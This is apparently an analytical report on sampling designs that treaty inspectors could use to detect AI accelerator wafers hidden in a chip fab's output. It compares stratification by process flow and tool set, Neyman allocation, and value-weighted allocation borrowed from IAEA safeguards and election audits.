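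Scanners have become faster since then. ASML (2026) told investors in April that owners of its NXE:3800E could upgrade it to 230 wafers an hour, and that a model rated at 260 would start shipping in 2027. Real output is well below these ratings. For the model rated at 160 wafers an hour, Maas and colleagues report a best week of just over 2,900 wafers a day, or 76 per cent of the rating. Of the 181 EUV scanners ASML had shipped by the end of 2022, only 51 exposed more than half a million wafers that year. Half a million is 36 per cent of what a rating of 160 an hour implies, though some of the other scanners were older models or had only just arrived.

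Harchandani puts the average for advanced logic in 2025 at 19 to 21 EUV exposures per wafer. An NXE:3800E running at 76 per cent of 230 wafers an hour makes about 127,000 exposures a month, enough for 6,300 wafers at 20 exposures each. It could support 9,100 wafers a month at 14 exposures each, but only 5,100 at 25.

Suppose the invented fab has five such scanners and declares 20,000 leading-edge wafers a month with 20 exposures each. Those wafers need 400,000 exposures, or about 48 per cent of the scanners' combined rating, so the declaration is believable. If all five scanners matched the best-week pace for the whole month, they could support 31,700 leading-edge wafers. The fab could not be secretly devoting all 50,000 of its wafers to leading-edge chips, but it could be making up to 11,700 more leading-edge wafers than it declares.

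Inspectors could narrow this gap by counting the exposures that the scanners make. Hiding 200 leading-edge accelerator wafers under an older node would add 4,000 exposures, or 1 per cent of the declared total. A fab could plausibly blame that on rework and test wafers. It could also overstate the number of layers. Declaring 21 exposures per wafer instead of the true 20 would stay within Harchandani's range and account for 20,000 extra exposures, enough for 1,000 hidden wafers. To prevent this, inspectors would have to compare the declared layers with the mask sets.

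Even a perfect count of exposures would not reveal accelerator wafers hidden among other leading-edge wafers. If the fab makes 200 accelerator wafers in place of 200 declared phone wafers, and both kinds need 20 exposures per wafer, the total does not change.

The limit also needs regular updating because scanners are getting faster. ASML's upgrade adds 10 wafers an hour to each NXE:3800E, which at the best-week pace would let the hypothetical fab make about 1,400 more leading-edge wafers a month without a new scanner. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* lists a platform in research that would handle at least 400 wafers an hour. More complex chips will offset some of these gains because they need more exposures per wafer. Harchandani projects an average of 25 to 30 EUV exposures per wafer in 2030.

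### Flows and tools that overlap

Many phone processors and accelerators share a process flow. TSMC designed N5 for both smartphones and high-performance computing, according to TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI*. Apple's A14 phone processor was made on N5, and Nvidia's H100 is made on a process in the same family. Inspectors could not reliably tell an A14 wafer from an H100 wafer by measuring gate pitch and transistor type, so they would have to examine the circuits. The overlap is similar in the previous generation. TSMC describes both N7 and N6 as widely adopted for 5G smartphones.

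A single design can also move between flows. TSMC's *Excellent power, performance and area benefit; proven process maturity* explains that N6 keeps the design rules of N7, so a customer can move an N7 chip to N6 at the same die size and with fewer mask layers. N6 uses EUV for a few layers, while N7 uses none. If a treaty put the two nodes in separate strata and required only light inspection of one, a fab able to run both could move an accelerator to the lightly inspected node at modest cost.

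Sometimes one flow runs on two groups of tools. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both High-NA and standard EUV scanners. It now sells some laptop processors made using High-NA scanners, with yields matching those from standard machines. Inspectors would do better to put all EUV scanners in one tool set, because a separate stratum for High-NA wafers would split identical products according to which scanner was free.

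Inspectors would still need separate counts of exposures on standard and High-NA scanners. ASML says that one High-NA exposure can replace three or four standard ones on some layers, whereas Harchandani's averages count each High-NA exposure as two. A fab that moved layers to High-NA would free time on its standard scanners, and inspectors who looked only at the standard scanners would underestimate how many wafers the fab could make.

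### Accelerators made without EUV

Dividing wafers by whether they pass through an EUV scanner would miss some accelerators, although it would be convenient because the scanners are the size of a bus and a fab needs few of them. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre processor in 2020, was made on TSMC's N7 process, which does not use EUV. Export controls have kept EUV scanners out of China, and SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend 910B with immersion scanners and multiple patterning. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers of the Ascend's main die on its 7- and 6-nanometre-class processes, although they also mentioned rumours of poor yields on large dies.

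Suppose the invented fab's monthly output includes 10,000 wafers from a 7-nanometre-class flow without EUV, besides the 20,000 leading-edge wafers made with EUV. If inspectors used all 281 inspections on the EUV wafers, they would have a 94 per cent chance of catching 200 accelerator wafers hidden there, assuming a perfect test, but no chance of catching 200 hidden in the 7-nanometre-class flow. Spreading the inspections evenly over all 30,000 wafers would give about an 85 per cent chance in either case.

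Counting scanners is a weaker check on these wafers because so many flows use immersion. Assume, for illustration, that a 7-nanometre-class wafer needs 35 immersion exposures, a leading-edge wafer 20 and a mature wafer 7. If the invented fab also makes 20,000 mature wafers a month, its declared output needs 890,000 immersion exposures a month. If it declared 200 7-nanometre-class accelerator wafers as mature, it would need only 5,600 more exposures than its declared output implies, or about 0.6 per cent. Immersion scanners are also faster, and both ASML and Nikon make them. AlphaSense's *ASML Holding NV Earnings* (2026) gives 330 wafers an hour for the next generation. An inspectorate would find it much harder to track every one of these scanners.

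### The bridge between two SMIC buildings

Two SMIC buildings are joined by a bridge, which is a problem for any plan that treats a building as the unit of inspection. Patel and colleagues explain that one is on the US Entity List and works on advanced logic, while the other can import equipment because it supposedly runs only "legacy processes". A wafer lot can start in the listed building, cross the bridge for a step on an imported machine, and return.

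If treaty inspectors drew their strata by building, each building's records would contain only part of the route of a lot that moved between two buildings. The fab could finish an accelerator wafer in the building where inspectors expected mature chips and enter it on that building's list. The capacity calculation would also fail if inspectors counted the scanners in one building and the wafers in the other.

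The bridge is convenient but not essential, since a van can carry sealed boxes of wafers between buildings. Patel and colleagues also find it suspicious that Pengjin, a start-up free to import most equipment, was building a plant across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the Entity List. A company can also have equipment delivered to a warehouse and install it elsewhere later. Patel and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control how a machine is used after it enters the country.

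*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that under some nuclear agreements, states also declare certain non-nuclear facilities, such as those next to nuclear sites, and inspectors can visit them. An AI treaty could similarly define a fab as all the buildings between which unfinished wafers move, regardless of who owns them or which export rules apply. Inspectors would then assign each lot to a stratum by its whole route, from bare silicon to finished wafer, and count scanners across the entire site. They would still need a way to detect unfinished wafers being moved by van to or from other buildings.

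### Choosing between flow and tool set

A useful dividing line should correspond to the ability to make accelerators. Process flow tracks that ability fairly well across nodes, because a 7-nanometre-class flow can produce a competitive accelerator and a 40-nanometre flow cannot, but it doesn't help inspectors within a node. Tool set is a better guide to what a fab could make next month, including with flows it has not declared, but a line based on EUV alone would miss SMIC's accelerators, which are made without it.

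Inspectors also need to verify the division between strata without relying on the operator's word. They can check process flow on the wafer itself, since false records cannot change its gate pitch or transistor type. To pass off an advanced wafer as a mature one, a fab would have to disguise the structures or swap the wafer. The detailed process route is easier to falsify because it exists mainly in the fab's records. To check the tool set, inspectors can count the scanners in the building and compare their serial numbers with ASML's delivery and service records. Establishing which scanners processed a particular wafer is harder. Intel's matched yields suggest that a finished chip may offer few clues, so inspectors would need trustworthy logs or cameras at the machines.

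Inspectors will want to compare results over time, so the strata need to be stable from month to month. The flow that made a finished wafer never changes, and a node family lasts for years, although the number of wafers in it rises and falls with orders. Tool sets usually change more slowly than that number, as fabs install and convert equipment. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) quotes an analyst who says TSMC is converting some 28-nanometre capacity at its Fab 15 in Taiwan to 3 nanometres. A project of that size is hard to hide from inspectors on site. Productivity upgrades are easier to miss and can take effect much sooner.

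Process flow is a better basis for the strata than the tool set because inspectors can check it on the wafers they sample. They can use the tool set to judge whether the declared size of each stratum is possible. If the fab declared no leading-edge wafers but owned five busy EUV scanners, inspectors would know something was wrong before examining any wafers.

### Four strata for the invented fab

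Inspectors divide the invented fab's monthly output of 50,000 wafers into four strata.

| Stratum | Declared contents | Wafers a month | Lots a month | Most advanced scanners required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leading-edge server and network chips | 5,000 | 200 | EUV |
| B | Leading-edge phone processors | 15,000 | 600 | EUV |
| C | 7-nanometre-class chips made without EUV | 10,000 | 400 | Immersion, with multiple patterning |
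| D | Chips from mature nodes, older than the 7-nanometre class | 20,000 | 800 | Immersion or older |

Inspectors can confirm two of the boundaries by measuring gate and metal pitch, which separate the leading-edge wafers in A and B from the wafers in C, and C from D. If the fab assigns an accelerator wafer from an advanced flow to D, measuring its gate pitch will reveal the error even if the inspector knows nothing about AI chips.

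The boundary between strata A and B depends on the product label. Wafers in both go through the same flow on the same five EUV scanners, and only the masks differ. The fab can therefore move an accelerator wafer from A to B by changing the declared product and the mask entries, without changing any manufacturing step. Inspectors may still want the boundary, because server and network chips need closer inspection than phone processors, but they cannot assume that the fab has put every wafer in the correct stratum.

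Stratum D is the largest and holds the wafers least suited to accelerators. In a simple random sample of 281 wafers, about 112 would come from D and about 28 from A.

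## Neyman allocation and the question it answers

Proportional allocation takes the same fraction of every stratum, so it would divide the 281 inspections much as a simple random sample does on average, with the largest share going to the mature chips in stratum D. The standard alternative in survey statistics is Neyman allocation, which makes each stratum's sample proportional to its size multiplied by its standard deviation, a measure of how much its wafers differ. For a fixed number of inspections, this gives the most precise estimate of a total. Inspectors could use it to estimate how many accelerators a fab makes, but it is poorly suited to finding a batch the fab has hidden.

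### From Polish workers to a general rule

The statistician Jerzy Neyman used the rule in a survey of Poland's working class. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) explains that workers were numerous in some districts and almost absent in others. He argues that it would be unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from a stratum where 60 per cent of people are workers as from one where 5 per cent are. But he also warns against always leaving out the second stratum, which may contain just as many workers in total, whose family lives may differ from those of workers in the first.

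The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow had published the same result in 1923. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, note that Neyman did not cite him and say the charitable explanation is that he overlooked the work. According to Lusinchi (2020), in *Chuprov and Neyman*, Neyman rediscovered the formulas without knowing of Tschuprow's work. When another statistician told him about it in 1950, he published an acknowledgement. Fienberg and Tanur think Neyman's version had more influence because he gave survey-takers a procedure to follow, while Tschuprow's papers were abstract and far from any application.

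### Deriving the allocation

Suppose stratum h contains N_h wafers and inspectors examine n_h of them. On each one they measure some quantity, such as the number of working dies. To estimate the fab's total, they multiply each stratum's sample mean by N_h and add the results. If S_h is the standard deviation of the quantity within the stratum, the variance of the estimated total is

V = Σ N_h² (1 − n_h/N_h) S_h² / n_h

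where Σ means a sum over all strata. The variance is the average squared error over all the samples that inspectors could have drawn. Each stratum's sample mean has a variance of S_h²/n_h, reduced by the factor in brackets because a sample that covers more of the stratum leaves less to chance. Multiplying the mean by N_h multiplies its variance by N_h². The strata's variances add up because inspectors sample each stratum independently.

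Multiplying out the brackets gives

V = Σ N_h² S_h² / n_h − Σ N_h S_h²

Only the first sum depends on the allocation. To minimise it while keeping the total number of inspections at n, add the constraint multiplied by an unknown constant λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

L = Σ N_h² S_h² / n_h + λ (Σ n_h − n)

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each n_h is zero. This means that N_h² S_h² / n_h² = λ, or n_h = N_h S_h / √λ. Since λ is the same for every stratum, n_h must be proportional to N_h S_h. The sample sizes also have to add up to n, so

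n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

where the sum in the denominator again runs over all strata. The quantity N_h² S_h² / n_h² is roughly the amount by which one more inspection in stratum h would reduce the variance. If it were larger in one stratum than in another, inspectors could gain precision by moving an inspection to the first.

Neyman derived the result by rearranging the variance into three terms, without using a Lagrange multiplier. Only one of the terms depends on the allocation, and he showed that it is zero when the sample sizes are proportional to N_h S_h. His derivation also gives the size of the gain over proportional allocation, which depends on how much the standard deviations differ between strata. If they are all equal, the two allocations are the same.

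When some inspections cost more than others, the constraint becomes a budget, Σ c_h n_h = C, where c_h is the cost of one inspection in stratum h. The same steps give N_h² S_h² / n_h² = λ c_h, and therefore

n_h ∝ N_h S_h / √c_h

where ∝ means "is proportional to". GUS's *Neyman allocation*, a definition from Poland's statistical office, includes this version. Because of the square root, a stratum where each inspection costs four times as much gets half the sample it would otherwise have had, relative to the other strata.

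### The invented fab with 281 inspections

Suppose inspectors want to estimate the number of mislabelled wafers in the invented fab. They score each wafer 1 if it is mislabelled and 0 if not. If a proportion p of a stratum's wafers are mislabelled, the standard deviation of the scores in that stratum is √(p(1 − p)). The inspectors guess p for each stratum.

| Stratum | Wafers (N) | Guessed rate (p) | Standard deviation (S) | N × S | Neyman allocation | Proportional allocation |
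|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 2% | 0.140 | 700 | 86 | 28 |
| B | 15,000 | 0.5% | 0.071 | 1,058 | 131 | 84 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.032 | 316 | 39 | 56 |
| D | 20,000 | 0.01% | 0.010 | 200 | 25 | 112 |

Stratum B gets the most inspections, although A's guessed rate is four times as high. This is because B is three times as large and, at low rates, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the rate. A still has the highest sampling fraction, at 1.7 per cent, compared with 0.87 per cent in B, 0.39 in C and 0.12 in D.

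If an inspection in stratum A cost four times as much as one elsewhere, because server and network chips need a detailed layout comparison, the sample would be smaller. A budget that would pay for 281 of the cheaper inspections would cover 182 wafers, with 33 from A, 100 from B, 30 from C and 19 from D. Stratum A would still take almost half the budget.

The guessed rates imply a total of 187 mislabelled wafers. With equal costs, Neyman allocation estimates this total with a standard error of 135, compared with 181 for proportional allocation and 182 for a simple random sample of the same size. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, from an online textbook, states that proportional allocation is always more precise than a simple random sample of the same size, but here the gain is tiny. Neyman allocation is the most precise of the three, but its standard error is still so large relative to the total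 that inspectors could say almost nothing about how many wafers the fab had mislabelled.

### Counting good dies

The rule works much better for quantities that vary from wafer to wafer. Suppose a treaty capped accelerator production, and a fab openly made 4,000 accelerator wafers in a month. Of these, 3,000 carry an established design and average 40 good dies per wafer, with a standard deviation of 4. The other 1,000 carry a new design and average 25, with a standard deviation of 12, because the fab has not yet brought the process under control.

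N × S is 12,000 for both designs, so inspectors who can test 100 wafers should take 50 of each. They would estimate the total of 145,000 good dies with a standard error of about 2,400, or 1.6 per cent. With proportional allocation they would need about 133 wafers to get the same standard error. A fab's test records from earlier months would give rough estimates of the standard deviations, except for products made in small numbers, which have too few wafers. For such cases, *Stratification and allocations*, a paper on practice at the French statistical office INSEE, describes estimating the spread of values in broad strata that contain many units and applying the resulting sampling fractions to finer strata. Inspectors could likewise estimate the variation in yield (the share of dies that work) for a whole family of products.

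The operator does not have to be completely trustworthy. If it declared two good dies too few on every wafer, it would understate the total by 8,000, which is more than three standard errors. Inspectors would probably notice, because the count would be wrong on every wafer they tested. The rule therefore suits an operator that cooperates, or one that inspectors suspect only of slightly misstating its figures. It does not suit an operator that hides accelerators on 200 wafers and reports the other 49,800 correctly.

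### Why the rule does not carry over to detection

Neyman described his subject as "par excellence the problem of statistical estimation", and his rule minimises the error in an estimated total. Treaty inspectors need a test more than an estimate, because a single confirmed mislabelled wafer would show that a fab had broken the treaty, and a follow-up investigation could establish whether there were 150 or 250 of them. *Stratified Variables Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2009) treats the verification of nuclear inventories as statistical testing, where the inspector may reach the wrong conclusion or raise a false alarm. The variance V measures neither the chance of missing a violation nor the chance of a false accusation. At the guessed rates, the 281 wafers would include two or three mislabelled ones on average, far too few for a good estimate of the total but enough to prove a violation.

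The rule also requires inspectors to know the standard deviations in advance. Zhao (2023) makes this point in *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* about experiments, where the rule divides subjects between treated and control groups. The problem is worse for mislabelled wafers because the standard deviation depends only on the rate of mislabelling. Inspectors who knew that 2 per cent of the wafers in A were mislabelled would already know that the fab had hidden about 100 wafers, and would hardly need the sample.

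Neyman warned that an allocation based on wrong guesses can also make the estimate less precise than proportional allocation would. Suppose all 187 mislabelled wafers are in D. Proportional allocation would still estimate their number with a standard error of 181, but the Neyman allocation, with only 25 inspections in D, would give a standard error of about 385. When inspectors cannot predict the variation, Neyman's advice is to sample each stratum in proportion to its size.

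An honest fab has no mislabelled wafers, so S_h is zero in every stratum and the formula divides zero by zero. Every allocation then estimates the total perfectly, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one to another. Inspectors who estimate S_h from their sample can also get zero in every stratum at a dishonest fab. If none of the 281 sampled wafers is mislabelled, they will report zero mislabelled wafers with a standard error of zero. But if 200 wafers were mislabelled, a simple random sample of that size would miss all of them about a third of the time.

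A defender of the rule could reply that the guessed rates are averages over what the fab might do. Suppose inspectors think there is a 5 per cent chance that the fab has mislabelled wafers at the guessed rates and a 95 per cent chance that it is honest. The average value of S_h² is then 5 per cent of its earlier value in every stratum, so the common factor cancels and the allocation is still 86, 131, 39 and 25. This arithmetic is correct, but the rates now describe how inspectors believe a violator would spread its wafers across the strata, and a violator can work out those beliefs and spread them differently.

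The Polish workers in Neyman's survey did not move to another district to avoid it, but a fab operator might well move its hidden wafers to avoid inspection. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) assume that a violator acts strategically, and therefore model inspection as a game between the inspector and the inspected party. *Applications of Inspection Games* uses the example of fare-dodging on public transport. The transport company chooses how often to check tickets and passengers decide whether to pay, so the company cannot treat the amount of fare-dodging as fixed when setting the number of checks.

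Under the Neyman allocation, inspectors are about fourteen times as likely to draw a given wafer from A as one from D. An operator that relabels an accelerator wafer from A to B halves the chance that inspectors will draw it. Passing accelerator wafers off as mature chips lowers that chance further. Even with a perfect test, 25 inspections in D would find at least one of 200 mislabelled wafers only about 22 per cent of the time. Keeping the plan secret would not help for long, because although the random draw conceals which wafers inspectors will take, after a few visits the operator can see roughly how many they take from each stratum.

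### Learning the variances from pilot data

When variances are unknown, survey statisticians typically estimate them from a small preliminary sample, called a pilot. Neyman recommended this approach. It is sensible for yield, but inspectors still have to make the pilot large enough.

In *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, Cai and Rafi (2022) compared Neyman allocation based on estimates from a small pilot with an equal split, in experiments with two groups. With a pilot of 20 subjects and normally distributed outcomes, the equal split was better whenever the ratio of the two groups' standard deviations was between 0.70 and 1.43. With one heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme values account for much of the variation, the equal split was better between 0.50 and 2.15, even with a pilot of 50. At best, Neyman allocation had half the variance of the equal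 split, but there was no limit to how much worse it could be.

The good-die example has a ratio of 3, outside all of these ranges, so even a modest pilot would probably help. Mislabelling is far less favourable, because almost every wafer scores 0 and the rest score 1. Kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is 3 for a normal distribution but about 1,000 for a yes-or-no property with a rate of 0.1 per cent.

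Suppose inspectors ran a pilot of 100 wafers in each stratum, which would be more work than the main sample. If the guessed rates were correct, the chance of finding no mislabelled wafers would be 13 per cent in A, 61 per cent in B, 90 per cent in C and 99 per cent in D. If the pilot finds none in a stratum, the estimated standard deviation there is zero, and the formula assigns that stratum no inspections. Cai and Rafi avoid this by using an equal split whenever one of the estimates is zero. In the invented fab, this rule would almost always lead inspectors to take about 70 wafers from each stratum, and they would have learned almost nothing from the 400 pilot inspections about how to divide the main sample.

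A longer record would not solve the problem either. Years of clean results from D might mean that the operator never hid anything there. They might also mean that the operator preferred to hide things in another stratum, and it could switch to D once inspectors moved their effort elsewhere.

### Mixing Neyman and proportional allocation

Another approach is to use the variance estimates but rely on them only partly. Rebecq and Merly-Alpa (2018), in *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, published by Statistics Canada, take a weighted average of the two allocations:

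n_h = α × (proportional n_h) + (1 − α) × (Neyman n_h)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. They write that business surveys at INSEE commonly set α at one half. Their own method relies on the fact that the variance changes little near the Neyman allocation. Inspectors can therefore move some way towards proportional allocation at little cost, and the method looks for the point beyond which precision starts to suffer noticeably.

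Rebecq and Merly-Alpa tested this on 102,172 French businesses with up to 100 employees, divided into 88 strata, with a target sample of 1,000 businesses. The method gave an α of 0.644.

| Allocation | Standard deviation of estimated total turnover (billion euros) | Standard deviation of estimated number of businesses in the Paris region, relative to proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 24.7 | 1.00 |
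| Mixed, α = 0.644 | 12.5 | 1.08 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 11.4 | 1.15 |
| Neyman | 9.8 | 1.67 |

They chose location because it is uncorrelated with turnover, for which they had computed the Neyman allocation. The pure Neyman allocation was best for turnover but much worse for location. The mixture with α at 0.644 achieved most of the gain on turnover and lost little on location. Inspectors would have a similar reason to use a mixture if they wanted one sample to estimate yield, output and other quantities.

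In the invented fab, an even mixture would take 57 wafers from A, 107 from B, 48 from C and 69 from D. If the guessed rates were correct, the standard error of the estimated number of mislabelled wafers would rise only from 135 to about 146. Every stratum would have at least half its sampling fraction under proportional allocation, and the chance of catching 200 mislabelled wafers in D would rise from about 22 to about 50 per cent.

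This improvement comes entirely from moving towards proportional allocation, and full proportional allocation would raise the chance to about 67 per cent. The variance formula's only effect is to take inspections away from D. The method for choosing α balances precision on one quantity against precision on others, and does not account for an operator that looks for the least inspected stratum.

*A Framework for Multiobjective and Uncertain Resource Allocation Problems in Survey Sampling* (Willems, 2025) offers two remedies for unreliable estimates. The first, for statisticians who know little about how their estimates might be wrong, penalises departures from a general-purpose allocation such as the proportional one, which has much the same effect as mixing. The second, for those who know more, is robust optimisation, which chooses the allocation that performs best in the worst case they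 consider possible. Robust optimisation is closer to what treaty inspectors need, because a violator will try to bring about the worst case. However, inspectors would have to judge each allocation by its detection probability and assume that the operator sees the plan before choosing where to hide the wafers.

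## Allocation by the value of what could be hidden

An operator that knows the inspection plan can hide accelerators in the part of a fab's output where inspectors are least likely to find them. Inspectors can work out in advance which part that is, and move inspections there until no hiding place is safer than any other. This leads to value-weighted allocation, in which each stratum's sampling fraction is roughly proportional to what one hidden wafer there is worth to a violator. The IAEA (1982) published a formula for this allocation in a safeguards manual, and computer scientists later derived the same formula for auditing elections.

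### Where hidden wafers are safest

A wafer's value weight, v, is the accelerator capacity it could yield if the fab mislabelled it, relative to a leading-edge accelerator wafer. It is 1 for any wafer made by a leading-edge flow and less for one made by an older flow. The goal quantity, G, is the smallest amount of hidden production that inspectors commit to detecting, measured in full-value wafers (v = 1). In the invented fab, G is 200 wafers. Nuclear inspectors use a "significant quantity" in the same way, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb.

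A violator that wants to hide all of G in stratum h has to mislabel G/v_h wafers there, which is 200 wafers at a weight of 1 but 500 at a weight of 0.4. Each of them escapes with probability 1 − e_h f_h, where f_h is the stratum's sampling fraction and e_h is the identification probability of the test used there. If the violator hides d_h wafers in each stratum, the chance that inspectors miss all of them is

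Π (1 − e_h f_h)^(d_h)

where Π means a product over all strata. If all the wafers are in stratum h, the chance is (1 − e_h f_h)^(G/v_h).

The violator will therefore choose the stratum with the highest chance of hiding one unit of value without discovery, which is (1 − e_h f_h)^(1/v_h). When the sampling fractions are small, this is the stratum with the lowest e_h f_h / v_h, the risk of discovery per unit of value. Suppose inspectors examine 1 per cent of every stratum with a perfect test. In a stratum with a weight of 1, hiding one unit of value takes one wafer, at a risk of 1 per cent. In a stratum with a weight of 0.4, it takes two and a half wafers, at a risk of about 2.5 per cent.

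*On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes* (Rivest, 2007) describes an election thief who ranks precincts in the same way. The thief's exact problem is harder than the violator's, because precincts vary in size and only certain combinations add up to the required number of votes. The wafers in a stratum are all alike for this purpose, so the simple ranking is enough for the violator. Rivest also assumes that the thief knows each precinct's chance of an audit, since the law or public documents may set out the method. A fab operator could learn the treaty's sampling rules just as easily.

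### Making every stratum equally risky

If one stratum has a lower risk per unit of value than the others, the violator will use it, and some of the inspections elsewhere are doing no good. Inspectors can raise the lowest risk by moving inspections into that stratum, and can continue until the ratio is the same everywhere. Let β be the chance of missing a violation of size G that inspectors are prepared to accept. They need

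(1 − e_h f_h)^(G/v_h) = β

in every stratum. Raising both sides to the power v_h/G gives 1 − e_h f_h = β^(v_h/G), and so

f_h = (1 − β^(v_h/G)) / e_h

Under this formula, a violator that splits G between strata has the same overall chance of escape as one that doesn't, because the exponents still add up to one.

For small v_h/G, the formula is close to f_h = v_h ln(1/β) / (e_h G), which is proportional to the value weight. With a perfect test, the total number of inspections is about ln(1/β) times the value of everything the fab makes, divided by G. Halving G doubles the number of inspections, while reducing β from 10 to 5 per cent adds only about 30 per cent, because ln(1/β) rises from 2.3 to 3.0.

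The violator does not lower its overall chance of being caught by working slowly. If it hides 20 full-value wafers a month for ten months, and the sampling fractions stay the same, inspectors still have a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one over the whole period. But their chance in any single month is only about 21 per cent, so the discovery may come late.

*Applications of Inspection Games* gives a way to choose β. If a state gains d from a successful violation and loses b if inspectors catch it, it does best to obey the treaty when β is below b/(b + d). At a β of 0.1, inspections deter any state for which d is less than nine times b. Estimating d and b for a real government would be guesswork, but the formula shows that a weakly enforced treaty needs a higher detection probability.

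The formula sometimes gives a sampling fraction above 1. Suppose a treaty set G at two full-value wafers and the test detected half of the mislabelled wafers it was used on. For a stratum with a weight of 1, the formula would give f = 1.37. Inspectors would have to cap f at 1, examining every wafer, and accept a detection probability of 75 per cent. With a perfect test, they never need to examine every wafer because, according to the IAEA manual, a sample larger than the number of genuine items must contain a false one.

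Rivest also caps each item's value at the value of the whole goal, G. If inspectors sampled sealed lots of 25 full-value wafers and G were 10, each lot would count as 10, since the violator would have no use for the other 15.

A stratum can also be too small to hold G. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (2023) models hiding places with limited room, each with its own probability of detection, and a seeker who tries to minimise the expected number of items left undiscovered. Treaty inspectors have an easier task because they need to find only one item. The value-weighted fraction still suits a small stratum, since whatever does not fit there must be hidden where the risk of detection is the same.

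### The IAEA formula

With a perfect test, the formula gives a sample of

n_h = N_h (1 − β^(v_h/G))

The IAEA manual has the same expression, with the average amount of nuclear material per item in place of v and the "goal amount" in place of G. The manual starts with a simpler problem than the one above. It treats each stratum separately and calculates how many items inspectors must examine to have a good chance of noticing if the whole goal amount has gone missing from that stratum. It then shows that the combined plan also works against a diverter who takes some material from each stratum.

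Its main example is a plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. The goal amount is 1,500 kilograms of uranium and β is 5 per cent. One stratum contains 12,000 items of 20 kilograms, and the formula gives a sample of 470. A second contains 47,760 items of 5 kilograms, and the formula gives 475. The samples are nearly the same size because the second stratum has about four times as many items, but each is worth a quarter as much to a diverter. A third stratum contains 2,770 items averaging less than half a kilogram, and needs only three inspections. Proportional allocation would have given it 41 of the plan's 994 inspections.

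The manual also solves the problem as a game. The diverter chooses which items to falsify to maximise the chance of escaping detection, and the inspector chooses the sample sizes that minimise this maximum. In the solution, each stratum's sample is proportional to the total amount of material in that stratum. The two largest strata need 479 and 477 inspections, almost the same as before, and the manual concludes that it matters little which of the two formulas is used.

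It also finds that the relative cost of inspecting different strata does not affect the allocation once the goal amount and β are fixed. Neyman allocation, by contrast, takes fewer samples where inspections cost more. The violator cares how likely inspectors are to draw a wafer, not what the test costs them, so sampling an expensive stratum less would make it the safest place to hide. When money is short, inspectors do better to accept a higher β in every stratum.

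The formula is still in use. The IAEA's 2022 glossary gives it with one small change, rounding the number of falsified items up to a whole number before calculating the sample size. The formula slightly overstates the sample size needed, but Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact size was never more than three items smaller in any case relevant to safeguards.

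### The same rule in election audits

After an election, officials in some places recount the paper ballots in a random sample of precincts and compare the results with the electronic totals. Someone altering the electronic totals can gain more votes in a large precinct than in a small one, so a precinct's size is like a value weight, and the number of votes needed to change the outcome is like G.

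*On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, a later paper by Aslam, Popa and Rivest that shares its title with an earlier one by Rivest, sets each precinct's chance of an audit at 1 − α^(e/M). Here e is the largest change in the margin that a thief could make in that precinct, M is the reported margin of victory, and α is the accepted chance of missing a fraud. This is the IAEA's formula with different letters. It comes from requiring that a thief be indifferent between corrupting one large precinct and two smaller ones with the same total number of votes.

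Aslam and colleagues tested the method on the 2004 results from an Ohio congressional district with 640 precincts, the largest of which had more than twelve times as many votes as the smallest. They assumed that the margin was 1 per cent and that a thief would change at most a fifth of the votes in any precinct. If all precincts had been the same size, a random sample of 93 would have given a 92 per cent chance of catching the fraud. With the real sizes the chance was only 67 per cent, because fraud in seven of the largest precincts was enough to change the result.

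Auditors could get back to 92 per cent by sampling 193 precincts with equal probability and recounting about 95,000 votes. Sampling by value required about 93 precincts and 51,000 votes on average. Boulder County in Colorado used the method to audit the 2008 general election, according to the county's *Procedure*.

Some people may object that unequal sampling is unfair. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* (2008) notes that giving ballots different chances of selection might raise legal problems, although sampling in proportion to possible error would resemble monetary unit sampling, a common method in financial auditing. A chip designer whose wafers all came from a leading-edge flow could object to a treaty on similar grounds. Inspectors could reasonably defend the weights if they set them by a published formula that applied to every customer.

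### Setting the value weights

A wafer's accelerator capacity is the number of good dies it could carry multiplied by the performance of each die:

v = (good dies × performance per die) ÷ (the same product for a leading-edge accelerator wafer)

The dies in question are the accelerators that the fab could have made with that process flow, whatever product it declared. A wafer declared as phone processors and made on a 5-nanometre flow could carry accelerators as good as any made on that flow, even though a phone processor is itself a poor accelerator. Strata A and B in the invented fab, which contain leading-edge server and phone chips, therefore both have a weight of 1.

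Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, can serve as the reference chip. It joins two dies of nearly the maximum size that together perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 1,125 trillion per die. If a wafer holds about 60 such dies and half of them work, its capacity is 30 × 1,125 trillion, or about 34,000 trillion operations a second.

The A100 is a suitable model for stratum C, which is made on a 7-nanometre-class flow without EUV. It is about as large as one B200 die and performs 312 trillion operations a second. The process is older and has fewer defects, so if 40 of the 60 dies on a wafer work, the wafer's capacity is about 12,500 trillion operations a second. That is 0.37 of the reference, and inspectors might round the weight to 0.4.

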